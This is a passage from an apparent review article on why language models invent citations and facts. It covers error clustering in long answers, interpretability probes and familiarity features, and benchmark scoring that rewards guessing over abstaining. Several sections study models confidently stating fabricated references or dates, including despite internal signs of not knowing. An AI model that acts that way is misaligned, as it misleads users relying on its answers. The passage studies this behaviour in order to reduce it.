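In the calculations, accuracy depended most on how much of the whole preceding answer was correct, not on whether the last few items were. In the biographies, an error was related only to the next fact. Models may therefore rely on their earlier output more when they calculate than when they recall facts, or the clusters of errors in biographies may not be propagation at all.

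### Do reliable facts run out?

If GPT-4o runs short of facts about a person's early life, it should be more accurate when it can switch to another topic halfway through. Zhao and colleagues compared biographies of about 400 words on one topic with biographies that gave two topics about 200 words each. They combined the answers so that both conditions covered each topic equally. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% with one topic per biography and 88.3% with two. For early life and personal life, it was 82.5% and 85.4%. Across the three pairs of topics, switching raised precision by 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points.

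We can again work out the precision of the added text. If the first 200 words on a topic are equally accurate in both conditions, the second 200 words on early life and career have a precision of

$$2 \times 86.0 - 88.3 = 83.7\%.$$

That is about 4.5 points below the figure for the first 200. The gap is nearly 6 points for early life and personal life. Neither error propagation nor a long context easily explains this, because the biographies in both conditions were equally long.

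Another comparison supports prediction 2 more directly. A 500-word biography covering a whole life was 90.5% accurate, but 400-word biographies restricted to early life or personal life averaged 82.5%, almost twice the share of errors. Part of the difference may be that sources contain less about people's childhoods and families than about their careers, but that would also leave the model with fewer stored facts.

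One example Zhao and colleagues use to illustrate facts exhaustion doesn't fit it well. GPT-4o's 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru wrongly says he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009. The 100-word version says he held that post from February 2010. If that date is correct, GPT-4o had stored it and still wrote a different one in the longer biography, so the error didn't come from running out of knowledge about the appointment. Under prediction 6, such errors should be rare.

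These experiments are the best evidence for facts exhaustion, but nearly all of them used a single model, GPT-4o, released in 2024. The tests of the three explanations used only biographies, except for the clustering test, which Zhao and colleagues repeated on other subjects. The experiments also show exhaustion only indirectly, through changes in accuracy. Zhao and colleagues did not measure what GPT-4o had stored about each person, so they couldn't check whether errors began when that knowledge ran out.

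In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) gave 16 smaller open models 600 requests, each containing five questions about one Wikipedia article. On average, the models answered the first question correctly 51.3% of the time and the fifth only 30.1%. Each request set the order of the questions, so this decline challenges the hypothesis that errors increase because models begin with the facts they know best.

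The later questions may have been harder. A language model wrote them from the article and could have started with basic facts before moving on to details. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also asked each question separately. If all five were equally difficult and position caused the entire decline, the separate answers should have been right about 51% of the time on average. Most of the models scored between 30% and 50%, so difficulty probably explains part of the decline.

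The models were also more likely to answer correctly after a run of correct answers than after a run of wrong ones. After four correct answers in a row, they got the fifth right 57% of the time, but after three wrong answers in a row, they got the next one right only 24% of the time. This pattern could come from differences between subjects rather than propagation, because the researchers had deliberately mixed very popular Wikipedia articles with very obscure ones. A model with four correct answers is probably dealing with a popular subject and would have a good chance on the fifth question anyway.

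### Asking for more references

Reference lists show more clearly than biographies how demand affects errors, because a user can ask for an exact number of references. Chen and colleagues asked nine models for 5, 10 or 15 references on each computer science topic. Every model became less accurate as the lists got longer.

| Model | Correct titles, 5 references | 10 references | 15 references | Implied for references 6–15 |
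|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, base | 57.1% | 42.1% | 32.5% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, instruction-tuned | 55.2% | 43.1% | 34.4% | 24.0% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 52.7% | 42.5% | 34.1% | 24.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.8% | 43.4% | 40.2% | 37.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-32B | 45.5% | 39.6% | 35.8% | 31.0% |
| Moonlight-16B | 44.8% | 37.0% | 31.2% | 24.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B | 39.8% | 28.3% | 22.5% | 13.9% |
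| Qwen2.5-14B | 39.1% | 31.6% | 29.1% | 24.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-14B | 22.0% | 12.7% | 10.9% | 5.4% |

The last column assumes that the first five references in a list of 15 are as accurate as a list of five. For Mistral Small, the calculation is

$$\frac{15 \times 34.1 - 5 \times 52.7}{10} \approx 24.8\%.$$

A user who asks Mistral for five references gets between two and three correct titles. Asking for ten more adds two or three correct titles and seven or eight wrong ones.

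The models ran out of papers they could reproduce, even though topics such as graph neural networks and machine translation each have thousands of papers. A comparison of two Qwen2.5 models supports this reading. Between 5 and 15 references, title accuracy fell by 26% in relative terms for the 14-billion-weight model but by only 12% for the 32-billion-weight model, which had probably memorized more papers.

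Chen and colleagues also found that the first two references in a list were clearly the most reliable. Accuracy dropped sharply at the third and then stayed about the same. They attribute this pattern to models using up their most reliable memories early. The plateau is evidence against steady snowballing, in which each invented reference would make the next ones worse.

But Mistral's averages don't fit that curve very well. If its accuracy had been level from the third reference onwards, its averages for 5 and 15 references would imply that about 95% of the first two titles were correct and that a list of ten would average about 39%. The actual average for ten was 42.5%, so Mistral's accuracy probably declined more gradually. The curve may not describe any one model, because it combines nine models and three list lengths, and only the longest lists include positions 11 to 15.

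Length affected some parts of a reference more than others. The following figures are simple averages over the nine models.

| Field | Correct, 5 references | Correct, 15 references | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 14.8% | 9.0% | 39% |
| Title | 44.7% | 30.1% | 33% |
| Year | 41.5% | 31.2% | 25% |
| Journal or conference | 31.5% | 24.4% | 23% |
| DOI | 30.1% | 23.6% | 22% |
| All fields | 4.9% | 2.9% | 42% |

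Author names were the least accurate part of the references at every list length. Chen and colleagues report that journals and conferences were always the next least accurate and that titles and years were the most accurate, but R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-14B got more journals and conferences right than titles when it had to give 10 or 15 references.

Accuracy fell by different amounts in different fields, which partly fits gap-filling. When a model can't recall a reference, a typical year or journal for the topic will often be correct by luck, so accuracy should fall less in these fields than for author lists, where a typical guess is almost never correct. DOIs don't fit this explanation, because they are very hard to guess but their accuracy fell the least. This is partly because Qwen2.5-32B got more than half of them right however many references it gave.

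The base version of Qwen3-30B, which has had no post-training, also lost accuracy as the lists grew, so post-training isn't needed to produce the decline. Chen and colleagues describe the differences between the base and instruction-tuned versions as negligible, and for titles they were small. But the instruction-tuned version got slightly more references right in every field, 3.1% against 2.3% in lists of 15.

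This experiment can't separate facts exhaustion from the other explanations as cleanly as the biographies did, because a longer list also has a longer context and more earlier errors. Comparing 15 references on one topic with five on each of three topics would help, since only facts exhaustion predicts that the three-topic list would be much more accurate. All nine models were fairly small. Larger models have probably stored more papers per topic, so their accuracy may not start to fall until much later in the list. The requests specified the number of references, which gave the models little opportunity to stop when their knowledge ran out.

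### Late errors when the source is available

In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found that errors also concentrate near the end of summaries, even though a model that is given the source can't run out of facts in the same way. They gave four small models documents of roughly 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and asked for summaries up to 30% as long as the original. Software split each summary into atomic facts and scored how well the document supported them.

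The table shows the results for two of the models on Wikipedia articles. Each figure is the average over eight document lengths, with 100 as a perfect score.

| Part of the summary | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 74.5 | 79.5 |
| Second fifth | 71.4 | 82.4 |
| Third fifth | 69.4 | 84.4 |
| Fourth fifth | 67.1 | 84.1 |
| Last fifth | 62.3 | 82.1 |

Llama's score fell throughout the summary and dropped most at the end. Yang and colleagues found the same tendency in Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o mini. Llama's score also declined on scientific papers and government reports. Mistral, however, often did worst at the beginning.

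These late errors conflict with prediction 5, which says that supplying the missing information removes the errors. Missing facts can't explain them, because every document contained what its summary needed. A long biography written from memory may therefore become less accurate as it goes on both because the model runs out of facts and because of whatever causes the late errors in summaries.

The scoring method may account for some of the drop. The software compared each fact with one passage of the source at a time and kept the best match. The last lines of a summary often draw general conclusions from the whole document, and no single passage fully supports such a conclusion, even when it is fair. This would also explain why summaries of only 100 to 200 words usually scored lowest at the end. However, under the same method, scores for human-written summaries of news articles dipped in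 the middle and recovered at the end. That may be because news summaries don't need to end with a general conclusion.

Yang and colleagues suspect that models gradually pay more attention to their own text and less to the source. To test this, they measured attention weights. In Llama, the weights for the last sentence of the summary were nearly four times those for the first and middle sentences. In Mistral, whose accuracy didn't decline, all three were similar. This fits their explanation, but it is a correlation based on two models that differ in many other ways.

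They also tried four remedies on Llama with documents of 7,000 tokens. AdaCAD, a method that gives the source more influence over each token, raised the scores for most of the summary but left the last fifth at 64. The most effective remedy, summarising chunks of the document separately and then merging the results, raised the last fifth from 64 to 75, about level with the rest of the summary.

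## Can the model tell that it is inventing?

None of the experiments on length measured what a model had stored about its subject, so the errors are their only evidence of a gap. If a model's answers or internal activity differed reliably between inventing and recalling, that would be more direct evidence, and software could use the difference to trigger a warning or an abstention. Without such a difference, only a check against an outside source, such as a library catalogue, could separate real references from invented ones.

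### Asking who wrote it, three times

In 2023, Agrawal and colleagues borrowed a technique from police interviews. Detectives question witnesses separately and ask open questions, because people who invent a story rarely invent the same details. The researchers treated separate conversations with one model as the witnesses.

"Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?" tested six models by asking each for five reference titles on each of 200 randomly chosen computer science topics, or 1,000 titles per model. A title counted as real if a Bing search for its exact words returned any result. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with Bing on at least 99. The share of invented titles ranged from 46.8% for GPT-4 to 76.7% for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

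The researchers then tested two ways of questioning a model about its own titles:

- A direct query asks whether the paper exists. They asked this ten times in each of three wordings, and a title's score was the share of answers that said yes.
- An indirect query asks who wrote the paper. They asked this in three separate conversations, then had the same model estimate how much the author lists overlapped. The score was the average overlap.

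In the paper's example, the model answered yes to a direct query about the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". When queried indirectly, it named Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai as authors in one conversation, and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another.

The AUC, a common measure of such scores, is the chance that a randomly chosen real title scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For GPT-4, indirect queries reached 0.878 and the best direct query 0.887. Indirect queries worked better than direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and combining the two worked best for every model. Neither type of query was effective on its own for the smaller Llama models.

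These results support prediction 4 within a single field, because the authors named for a given title tended to stay the same for real papers and vary for invented ones. Some of the failures fit the exception for cases where one filler is far more typical than the rest. For example, GPT-4 invented the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making", which resembles the real textbook "Introduction to Operations Research". In all three conversations it named the real book's authors, Hillier and Lieberman.

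The check can also fail by flagging a real paper as invented. A model may have stored the paper's title without its authors, so its answers will vary as if the paper didn't exist. This is probably common, since models got author lists wrong more often than any other citation field in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that if a model can identify its own inventions, the fault may lie more in how software generates text than in training. That is only partly right. The consistency check can show that a title is invented, so a better way of generating text could make GPT-4 leave the reference out, but neither can supply the missing paper.

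Later work has applied the same idea to other outputs. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), the audit of ten models discussed earlier, whole references that reappeared in a second run were about three times as likely to match a real work. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes a method that generates one answer without randomness and several more with it, then returns the first answer if at least half of the others agree and abstains otherwise.

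Reasoning models, which generate intermediate text before they answer, may do some of this checking without extra queries. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) tested the model at low and high reasoning effort by having it suggest 20 references related to a given paper, without using a search tool. More of the references were verifiable at high effort. Self-checking would explain this, but so would better recall or a preference for famous papers.

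### A default answer of "I don't know"

Repeated questioning uses only a model's answers. Other researchers examine its hidden states, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token. They look for features, which are patterns in these numbers that appear when the text is about a particular thing, such as Texas or an unfamiliar name.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how features affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by the company. They built a simplified copy of the model whose parts are easier to interpret and followed the connections between them. They then strengthened or weakened features in the original model to see whether its output changed as the copy predicted.

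One of their examples is a name the model doesn't recognise, Michael Batkin. When Haiku simply continues the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it writes "Pickleball", a typical filler for that position. When a user asks the same question in a chat, Haiku replies that it can't find a sports figure of that name. Lindsey and colleagues explain the chat behaviour with a circuit, a set of connected features:

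1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so declining is the default.
2. Names activate "unknown name" features, also by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the other two groups, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

If this is right, Haiku declines unless something looks familiar enough to switch that default off, so it doesn't need to detect a gap. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, Haiku named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features on the Jordan question, it sometimes gave words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

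The circuit can also fail on citations. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is real and famous, but Karpathy didn't write it, so the citation is corrupted rather than fabricated. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of Lindsey's less famous co-authors, Haiku declined.

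For Karpathy, several "known entity" and "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and Haiku declined to answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, even though Haiku couldn't recall a paper of his.

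The experiment supports the first part of that explanation better than the second. Suppressing the familiarity features changed the answer, so they helped to cause it. But the main evidence that Haiku couldn't recall a paper by Karpathy is that it named the wrong one. That reasoning is circular, and a fair test of gap-filling has to avoid it. Asking for his papers in several other ways would have helped. If Haiku had then named a real one, its original answer would have been an error about something it had stored, which should be rare under prediction 6.

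The circuit is only part of the mechanism. The researchers had to change features far beyond their normal strength to get clear effects, and strengthening the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question. They also say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are successes.

### Features for known and unknown names

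In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found familiarity features similar to Claude's in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. This test is less circular than inferring a gap in the model's knowledge from a single error.

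They then searched for features that were active on one group and not the other across all four types of name. In the smaller Gemma model, the best "unknown" feature was active on the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and on two non-existent works, the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". They also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" features were active more often on these titles, and the "known" features less often.

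To test whether the "unknown" feature causes the model to decline questions, the researchers asked the smaller Gemma 100 questions about unknown names. Without any intervention, it declined some of them. It declined almost all of them when the researchers strengthened the feature, and far fewer when they altered the weights so that the model could no longer produce it. The drop after removal is the better evidence because it shows that the model normally uses the feature. The strengthening test shows only what the feature can do at extreme strength, since the added signal was about twice as large as the hidden state it was added to. The effects were smaller in the other two models.

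Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base version of Gemma, before post-training, and they still affected the chat version. So pretraining had already produced a signal for unfamiliar names, and post-training seems to have connected it to declining to answer. The signal also affects recall. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature on a familiar name, the parts of the model that normally extract facts about names gave it less weight.

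A model can have such a signal without reporting it. When the researchers asked the smaller Gemma whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Strengthening or weakening the features shifted that answer only slightly.

The four types of name did not include publications. A basketball player's name is either familiar or not, but an invented title usually consists of familiar words in a familiar order. "Sleep loss and working memory in night-shift nurses" has no word as odd as "Joordan", so a feature for unfamiliar names may respond only weakly to it.

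### Catching inventions during a long answer

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, tested whether hidden states reveal invented names, dates and citations in long answers. They used a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states. In its simplest form, the probe multiplies each number in the hidden state $\mathbf{h}_i$ of token $i$ by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

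$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b).$$

Here $p_i$ is the estimated probability that the token is part of something the model invented, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are the numbers the probe learns, and $\sigma$ maps any value to the range from 0 to 1. The score for a whole name or citation is the highest score among its tokens. To produce the training data, another model used web search to check each name, date and citation in thousands of answers. Some of the prompts encouraged the models to give references.

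The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B on long factual answers. The last column gives the share of inventions that each method catches when it wrongly flags 10% of real items.

| Method | AUC | Inventions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the next token (entropy) | 0.71 | 30% |
| Disagreement between repeated answers (semantic entropy) | 0.71 | 39% |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe plus small changes to the model | 0.90 | 72% |

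The probes performed better than measuring disagreement between repeated answers, a method close to the idea behind indirect queries, especially on long text. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods were almost equal on short trivia questions (0.92 for the simple probe and 0.91 for disagreement), but on long answers the probe scored 0.85 and disagreement 0.72.

Even the best probe would give many false warnings. Suppose an answer contains 100 names, dates and citations, 20 of them invented. The probe would flag 14 or 15 of the inventions along with 8 real items, so more than a third of its warnings would be wrong. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping a model whenever a probe's score got too high. The remaining answers were more accurate, but a meaningful reduction in false answers also meant losing about half of the correct ones.

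Errors in the labels make the probe's accuracy hard to measure. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. In a separate test, the labelling software caught 81% of the errors the researchers planted but also flagged 16% of the unchanged items. Anything the software couldn't confirm counted as invented, so the probe may have learned partly to recognise obscure items, whether or not they were real.

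A probe also worked on text that its own model hadn't written. The researchers fed one model's answers through another and applied the second model's probe. The AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when they used each probe on its own model's answers. Because the second model had invented nothing, most of the signal must come from reading the text rather than inventing it, much as a reader might sense that a name doesn't fit. Probes on larger models worked better, as one would expect if the signal depends on what the reading model has stored, but those probes also had more parameters, which may explain some of the improvement.

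### Probes and neurons for each part of a reference

Chen and colleagues applied probes to references alone. They took references generated by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, labelled each field as right or wrong, and fed the finished references back through the model. They trained a separate probe for each field and tested it on topics that weren't in its training data.

Probes tested on the citation field they were trained on reached AUCs between 0.81 and 0.92. On other fields, their AUCs fell to between 0.46 and 0.59, which is close to guessing. The researchers conclude that the model encodes errors in each field separately. If so, a model's internal state could reflect that it has no authors for a paper without reflecting that the title is also wrong.

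The probes may instead have learned which words tend to be wrong. The year probe worked best at layer 2 of 64, where a model has done little more than identify each token and its neighbours. The author-name probe peaked at 0.935 in layer 46, but its lowest score, in layer 8, was still 0.892. A probe could do fairly well by learning that certain years or surnames are often wrong, but that would not help it judge a DOI. The classifier in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* scored in the same range using only the text of citations. To show that the probes detect something more, researchers would have to compare them with a text-only classifier on the same references.

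The separation between fields was also weaker in Mistral Small. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test on that model, probes again worked within each field but transferred noticeably better between fields.

These probes can't show whether the model registers a gap before it writes something false. Chen and colleagues say it may be possible to detect an error before the model produces any output, but they apply their probes only to finished references. Obeso and colleagues come closer by running their probes while the model is still writing its answer, but these probes also score each token only after the model has chosen it.

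Chen and colleagues also looked for neurons, the smallest computing units in a model, whose activity correlated with errors. Out of about 1.8 million, they kept between 30 and 224 for each field. They then had the model write new references with these neurons switched off or their activity multiplied by four. For comparison, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Field | Correct, model unchanged | Field's neurons off | Random neurons off | Field's neurons amplified |
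|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% | 27.7% |
| Journal or conference | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% | 38.1% |

Switching off the selected neurons made titles and authors more accurate, but years and journals less accurate. Across the five fields, the average gain over the unchanged model was only one percentage point. The gains in titles and authors were also small for the size of the sample. Each condition covered ten topics, two citation styles and five references per prompt, or about 100 references, so the improvement in titles comes from six or seven references.

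The comparison with random neurons looks better because switching off random neurons did so much damage. The selected neurons came out ahead in four fields and level in the fifth, with a P value of 0.062, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The tied field drops out of the test, and the smallest P value that four pairs can give is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = 0.0625.$$

The result was therefore as strong as four pairs allow, but four pairs are too few to reach significance. Amplification lowered accuracy in all five fields, and the P value of 0.031 is likewise the smallest possible for five pairs. This drop in accuracy is the clearest sign that the neurons matter. However, the researchers did not amplify random neurons for comparison, and multiplying any set of neurons by four might lower accuracy.

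Some effects also crossed between fields, so the neurons are probably less specific to one field than their selection suggests. Switching off the title neurons raised year accuracy to 54.5%, while switching off the year neurons lowered it to 46.5%. Amplifying the title neurons reduced the number of correct author lists to zero.

If the improvement in titles is real, a simple version of gap-filling has trouble explaining it. Switching off neurons can't give a model new facts, so any additional real titles must already have been stored in its weights. The model might have switched to citing better-known papers, or the neurons might normally interfere with recall.

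### One gap signal or several?

A single signal for missing knowledge would have to work for both familiar and unfamiliar subjects. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that internal signals often fail when the subject is familiar. They gave 12,293 incomplete sentences about facts, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", to Llama-3-8B, which completed 3,506 correctly and 8,787 incorrectly.

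They then grouped the errors by how much each one depended on the subject's name. They blocked information about the name from reaching the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. An error counted as associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers. For example, a model might place Obama's birth in Chicago because his name and that city often appear together. There were 1,406 associated errors. The other 7,381 depended less on the name, as when a model makes up a birthplace for somebody it has no information about.

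| | Associated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for telling them from correct answers | 0.48–0.69 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Declined after training to decline such questions | 33% | 82% |

The signals that researchers had taken for signs of truth therefore mostly show whether the model is using stored information about the subject. Part of the contrast arises because Cheang and colleagues selected the associated errors for resembling correct answers in one respect. But when they disturbed the hidden states of the name and of the last token, which they had not used in the selection, the associated errors again behaved like correct answers.

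The signals are weakest on famous subjects. Associated errors made up about 1% of errors on the least popular subjects but 29% on the most popular. Greater coverage therefore makes errors rarer, as stated in prediction 1, but it also makes a larger share of the remaining errors hard to detect from the model's internals. The Karpathy answer looks like an associated error, although Cheang and colleagues didn't test references.

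Besides the features for unfamiliar names, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in a chat version of Gemma that was more active just before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on statements about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. They found it using questions the model had answered rather than declined, so it can be active even when the model goes on to give a false answer.

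Some evidence suggests that different kinds of error share a common signal. A probe from Obeso and colleagues that covers names, dates and citations also separated right from wrong answers to mathematics problems, which it hadn't seen in training (an AUC of 0.86 for the simple probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama). But a probe trained on a mixture of errors can combine several signals into one score. Chen and colleagues' probes failed to transfer, although that doesn't rule out a common signal. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that simple linear probes miss more complex patterns, and a common signal could be one of those patterns.

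If a model can tell that it is inventing a citation, it probably relies on several partial signals rather than a single one. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) traced even an easier task, deciding to cite a document that the user has supplied, to many components working together in Llama-3.1-8B. Those components rely heavily on whether the same names appear in the question and the document.

These signals all seem to respond more to familiarity than to truth. They should work best when everything about a reference is unfamiliar to the model, and worst when the reference combines familiar parts in a new way. The Schleider reference consists almost entirely of familiar parts, so these signals would have had very little unfamiliar material to detect.

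## Why does the model answer instead of leaving a gap?

Gap-filling treats two questions as one: what a model writes when it has no stored fact, and why it writes anything at all. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Gap-filling predicts ordinary dates that vary from run to run, but it doesn't explain why the model answered when it had the option not to.

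Pretraining partly explains why the model answers. People who can't recall a reference usually leave it out of their paper, so the reference lists in the training data contain almost no entries marked as unknown. A base model that continues such a list will write another reference.

Developers can use post-training to teach a model to leave a gap instead of guessing, and the default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests that this can work. It is harder to explain why so many assistants still guess.

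### Why guessing wins on most tests

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests. Developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and a typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$1 \times p + 0 \times (1 - p) = p.$$

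Abstaining always scores 0, so a guess can't score lower, and it scores higher on average whenever $p$, its chance of being right, is above zero. A blind guess at a birthday, for example, averages about 1/365 of a point.

Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions. One declines to answer the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets four right. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers will rank the guessing model higher, 64 to 60, even though it makes 36 false statements and the one that declines makes none.

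Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, but the rubric may still score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer with an invented detail. Language models also grade several of the other benchmarks, and they sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as correct, which rewards guessing even more. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that more tests for hallucination would help much while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses.

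### Charging for wrong answers

They propose adding a confidence threshold, $t$, to the instructions of existing benchmarks. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would lose $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score of a guess is then

$$p - (1 - p)\,\frac{t}{1 - t},$$

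which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.5$ a wrong answer costs 1 point, and at $t = 0.9$ it costs 9. (The paper gives the penalty at $t = 0.75$ as 2, but the formula gives 3.)

| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

A guess with a 60% chance of being right is worth making at $t = 0.5$ but not at $t = 0.9$.

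The rule makes a large difference to reference lists. Suppose that a user asks for 20 references, and that a model can recall ten papers with 95% confidence and has a 1% chance of being right with each of the others. If a test scores each reference separately, the expected totals are:

| Scoring | Ten references | Twenty references |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 9.5 | 9.6 |
| $t = 0.5$ | 9.0 | −0.8 |
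| $t = 0.9$ | 5.0 | −84.0 |

The ten invented references raise the score by a tenth of a point when there is no penalty, but with either penalty the model should stop at ten references.

To follow the rule, a model needs a usable estimate of $p$, and internal signals that mostly track familiarity provide only a rough one.

### Objections to the grading argument

Kalai and colleagues assume that developers train and select models to do well on these benchmarks. Their argument depends on this, because a benchmark doesn't itself change a model's weights. The assumption is plausible, since companies advertise their results, but the paper includes no experiment comparing two models that differ only in how they were graded.

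Grading also can't explain why base models fabricate references. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and use grading only to explain why post-training doesn't remove hallucinations.

Another objection is that any penalty for a false reference is arbitrary, because the right one depends on who will use the reference. A medical guideline needs more caution than a reading list. Kalai and colleagues reply that an arbitrary penalty is still fair if the instructions state it, just as older versions of the American SAT told students that wrong answers would lose them points. A single model could then do best under any penalty by answering less often when the penalty is higher. If the instructions don't state the penalty, developers have to guess how much caution the test rewards.

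Long answers are harder to fit into this scheme. For simplicity, Kalai and colleagues count a response as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, though they say that degrees of error would be more natural. Consider a list of 20 references, each with a 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole list is right is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%.$$

If a list of references is scored as a single answer at $t = 0.5$, the model would do better to answer "I don't know" than to give a list in which 19 of 20 references are probably real. Scoring each reference separately avoids this, but then somebody has to check each one.

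### How models learn to treat unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence on training in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. Fine-tuning, which makes up most of post-training, means training a pretrained model further on a smaller set of examples. Some of those examples will contain facts the model never stored. Kang and colleagues argue that these unfamiliar examples teach the model what kind of response to give when it doesn't know the answer.

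Training pushes the model to reduce its prediction error, or loss, even on questions it can't answer. The best it can do there is to give the same spread of responses to all of them:

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i).$$

Here $s_i$ is the training signal for example $i$, such as the correct answer, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. In supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate sample answers, $P_{\text{unf}}$ is how often each answer occurs among the unfamiliar examples. The small models in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment did something similar during the plateau, when they gave every person the same set of birth-city probabilities.

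Kang and colleagues tested this by training two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. For the first, the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For the second, they were always B or C. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities moved towards an even split among all four letters, and the second model's towards an even split between B and C.

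They then fine-tuned the model on short trivia questions. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the original model got it wrong in more than six of 12 attempts, and compared three sets of training answers:

- With the correct answer to every question, the model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the answer to the unfamiliar questions, it abstained more and more instead.
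- With the same number of "I don't know" answers assigned at random, it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

The random version shows that training data teaches a model when to abstain only if the abstentions appear on questions that model itself can't answer.

This result changes the gap-filling account, because the three versions were missing the same facts but filled the gaps differently. What counts as a typical filler therefore depends on the fine-tuning examples as well as the pretraining text. If developers fine-tune a model on good literature reviews that cite papers it hasn't stored, it may learn to answer such requests with specific, confident references. Kang and colleagues didn't test references, so this is a guess.

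They also varied the reward for abstaining, which comes close to the experiment missing from the grading argument. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. Both versions gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also cost 3 points, the model increasingly guessed as questions became less familiar. When abstaining cost nothing, it increasingly said "I don't know". Guessing pays in the second version only if

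$$2p - 3(1 - p) > 0,$$

or $p > 0.6$, so these rewards are equivalent to a threshold of $t = 0.6$. Rewards can therefore cause guessing when developers train on them directly. Benchmarks have a less direct influence, which this experiment didn't measure.

### From short answers to biographies

Relabelling is harder for long answers, because a biography usually mixes facts that are familiar to the model with facts that aren't. Somebody would have to write a version of each biography that left out only the unfamiliar facts. Kang and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning for biographies and for summaries of books and films. The model gained 2 points for each true fact and lost 3 for each false one, and omitting a fact didn't change its score.

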